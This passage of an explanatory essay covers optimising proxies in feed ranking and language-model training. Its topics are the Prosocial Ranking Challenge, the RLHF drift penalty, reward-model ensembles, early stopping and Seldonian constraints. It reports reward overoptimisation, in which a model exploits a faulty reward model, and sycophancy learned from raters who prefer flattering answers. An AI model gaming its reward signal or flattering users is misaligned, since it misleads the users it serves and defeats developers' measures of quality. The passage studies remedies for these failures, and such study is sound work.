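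Feeds that follow users' wishes might also narrow what those users see. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked Twitter feeds by stated preference, most of the fall in partisanship came from removing posts by users' political opponents. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggests limiting how far users can move the prevalence of a value in their feed from what is typical for other users, though its experiments didn't test such a limit.

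A platform could instead promote posts that reduce hostility, whether or not users ask for them. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five such rankings on 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 American election. A browser extension changed what participants saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap in warmth towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

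Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. X's algorithm was evidently not maximising the time people spent there, so a less divisive feed need not reduce time on a platform. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 standard deviations), mostly because of two rankings that added news or posts that challenge political stereotypes. A feed can apparently become a little better for society while becoming a little worse for its users. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so a full launch might have larger effects in either direction.

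### Penalties and early stopping

Survey answers and stated interests are still proxies, so pushing hard enough on them could also do harm. For language models, the drift penalty in RLHF is meant to limit such harm. The usual training objective is to maximise the average, over prompts x and the model's answers y, of:

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the answer.
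- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have given it.
- β sets the price of drifting.

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3. With β at 0.2, the answer loses 0.46 points of reward, so it must score at least that much higher to be worth the change. With β at 0.01, it loses only 0.02.

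Coste, Anwar and colleagues measured how large the penalty needs to be in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and, in some runs, mislabelled 25 per cent of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between raters. With a single reward model, the penalty's coefficient, β, had to be 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, and a penalty that strong also prevented much of the improvement. Kwa and colleagues proved that no such penalty guarantees a useful model if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

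A developer can also stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty affected the true score much as early stopping did. Their formula for best-of-n sampling suggests that the timing needn't be exact. In the earlier example, where the true score peaked at 1.25 at a distance of 2.5, stopping at 2 or 3 gives 1.2, only 4 per cent less. Those distances correspond to about 150 and 22,000 answers per prompt.

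But to stop early, a developer has to know roughly when performance on the true goal peaks, which requires some measure of that goal, such as fresh human ratings at intervals. Early stopping also works best when performance declines gradually after the peak, which it didn't in some of Pan and colleagues' simulations.

### Trusting the lowest of several scores

Coste and colleagues also trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and combined the models' scores in three ways. The scores in this example are invented.

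| | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that fools one reward model | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| Sound answer | 1.2, 1.1, 1.3, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.20 |

Averaging the models' scores favours an answer that exploits a single faulty model. Using the lowest score ignores that model's inflated score, and subtracting part of the variance penalises answers that the models score differently.

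In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, both cautious methods prevented overoptimisation. The final true score was about 30 per cent higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75 per cent higher when a quarter of them were wrong. Plain averaging still led to overoptimisation with the noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a penalty of 0.01, which barely reduced performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large.

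Taking the lowest score from five reward models makes good use of the instability that D'Amour and colleagues found between copies of a model, because errors that depend on the seed show up as disagreement. It doesn't reveal errors that come from the data, since all five models learn them. If raters prefer flattery, five reward models trained on their choices will probably agree that the flattering answer is best, and even the lowest score will be high.

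Running several reward models also takes more memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points this out and proposes a way to estimate uncertainty that needs less of both. Coste and colleagues consider the extra demands modest compared with those of training one much larger reward model from scratch. Their language model had only 1.4 billion parameters, so the experiment is better evidence for the principle than for how much a current chatbot would benefit.

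### Constraints with a statistical guarantee

Penalties make bad results less attractive to the algorithm but don't say how likely they are. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, propose algorithms that let the user name a behaviour to avoid and the highest acceptable chance of it. They call these algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The algorithm still tries to maximise its usual objective, but it must also satisfy:

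Pr(g(model) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The function g measures the unwanted behaviour and is above zero when the model breaks the user's limit. The probability is over the random sample of data the algorithm receives, so if it ran on many fresh samples, at most a fraction δ of the runs would produce a model that breaks the limit.

One of their examples predicts university applicants' grades from nine entrance exams, using the records of 43,303 students. Three standard methods predicted grades that were much too high for men and too low for women. The researchers required the average errors for men and women to differ by no more than 0.05 grade points, and set δ to about 5 per cent.

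To meet such a requirement, an algorithm can set aside some of the students, use the rest to find an accurate model that seems likely to pass, and then test that model on the students it set aside. Suppose it set aside 10,000 students, half of them women, and the model's average errors for women and men differ by 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.8 for individual errors. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.04. The whole interval is within the limit, so the algorithm returns the model.

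With only 1,000 students and the same difference, the interval would run from −0.09 to 0.11. The algorithm couldn't rule out a violation, so it would return no model. This answer is called "No Solution Found" in the version of the work published in *Science* in 2019. It means that the data can't establish that this model is fair enough, though a fair model may still exist. The university could collect more records, relax the limit or accept a higher risk. It shouldn't keep submitting new models to the same test, because eventually one would pass by luck.

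In the real data, two versions of the Seldonian algorithm avoided the gap between men and women that the standard methods produced. Thomas and colleagues also tested the approach on insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often chose doses that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials. It kept the existing treatment until it had enough evidence for a better one, which took the equivalent of three to six months of data.

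### Harms that nobody thought to specify

Thomas and colleagues say that their method doesn't prevent behaviour the user never considered. For example, a hospital that asked for equally accurate cost predictions for Black and white patients might well have approved the audited health tool, because patients with the same score had similar costs. The hospital would have found the problem only by asking that Black and white patients with the same score be equally healthy, and it would have had to understand the mistake already to ask for that.

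The guarantee also requires a measurable harm. A rule that a model must not encourage a user's delusions would need a reliable test, which would itself be a proxy. And the guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the data, so a hospital with different patients would need to test the model again.

The "user" in this method is whoever runs the algorithm. In the grades example, that is the university, not the applicants, who may care more about whether an error denies them a place than about average errors. Constraints give the people at risk more say only if those people help to choose the constraints.

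### What companies have reason to adopt

Companies may adopt a remedy that reduces short-term engagement if they expect it to improve long-run retention. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) argues that executives care most about retention and would generally give up a substantial amount of engagement for it. Writers in Lawfare with long experience of working in and studying large platforms also reject the idea that companies focus on engagement alone. They know the industry well, though some may be inclined to defend it.

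Adoption so far fits this account. YouTube, Facebook and Kuaishou all use survey answers in ranking, and Meta has put its editable interests on both Instagram and Facebook. Meta and YouTube justify their changes partly by retention. Companies seem much less likely to adopt a signal that improves users' lives but leads them to visit less often. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* concedes that platforms often use engagement to decide what to launch, and expects that any value-based ranking would operate alongside it. Bluesky avoids the problem by letting outsiders build feeds. Popowski and colleagues report that tens of thousands of these feeds exist and that some have tens of thousands of users.

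Chatbot developers have a stronger reason to limit optimisation, because an overoptimised model soon produces answers that customers dislike. OpenAI was using a drift penalty in 2022. This incentive doesn't protect users from flattery, because many of them enjoy it. Seldonian constraints might appeal most to a hospital, bank or university that has to defend its decisions in court, but an algorithm that sometimes returns no model is hard to sell to developers with a launch deadline.

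Regulation could change these incentives. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. A chronological feed can satisfy that rule, although the experiments on Twitter and Facebook give little reason to think users are better off with one. The rule lets users opt out of the personalised ranking but doesn't require companies to train that ranking on anything closer to what users want.
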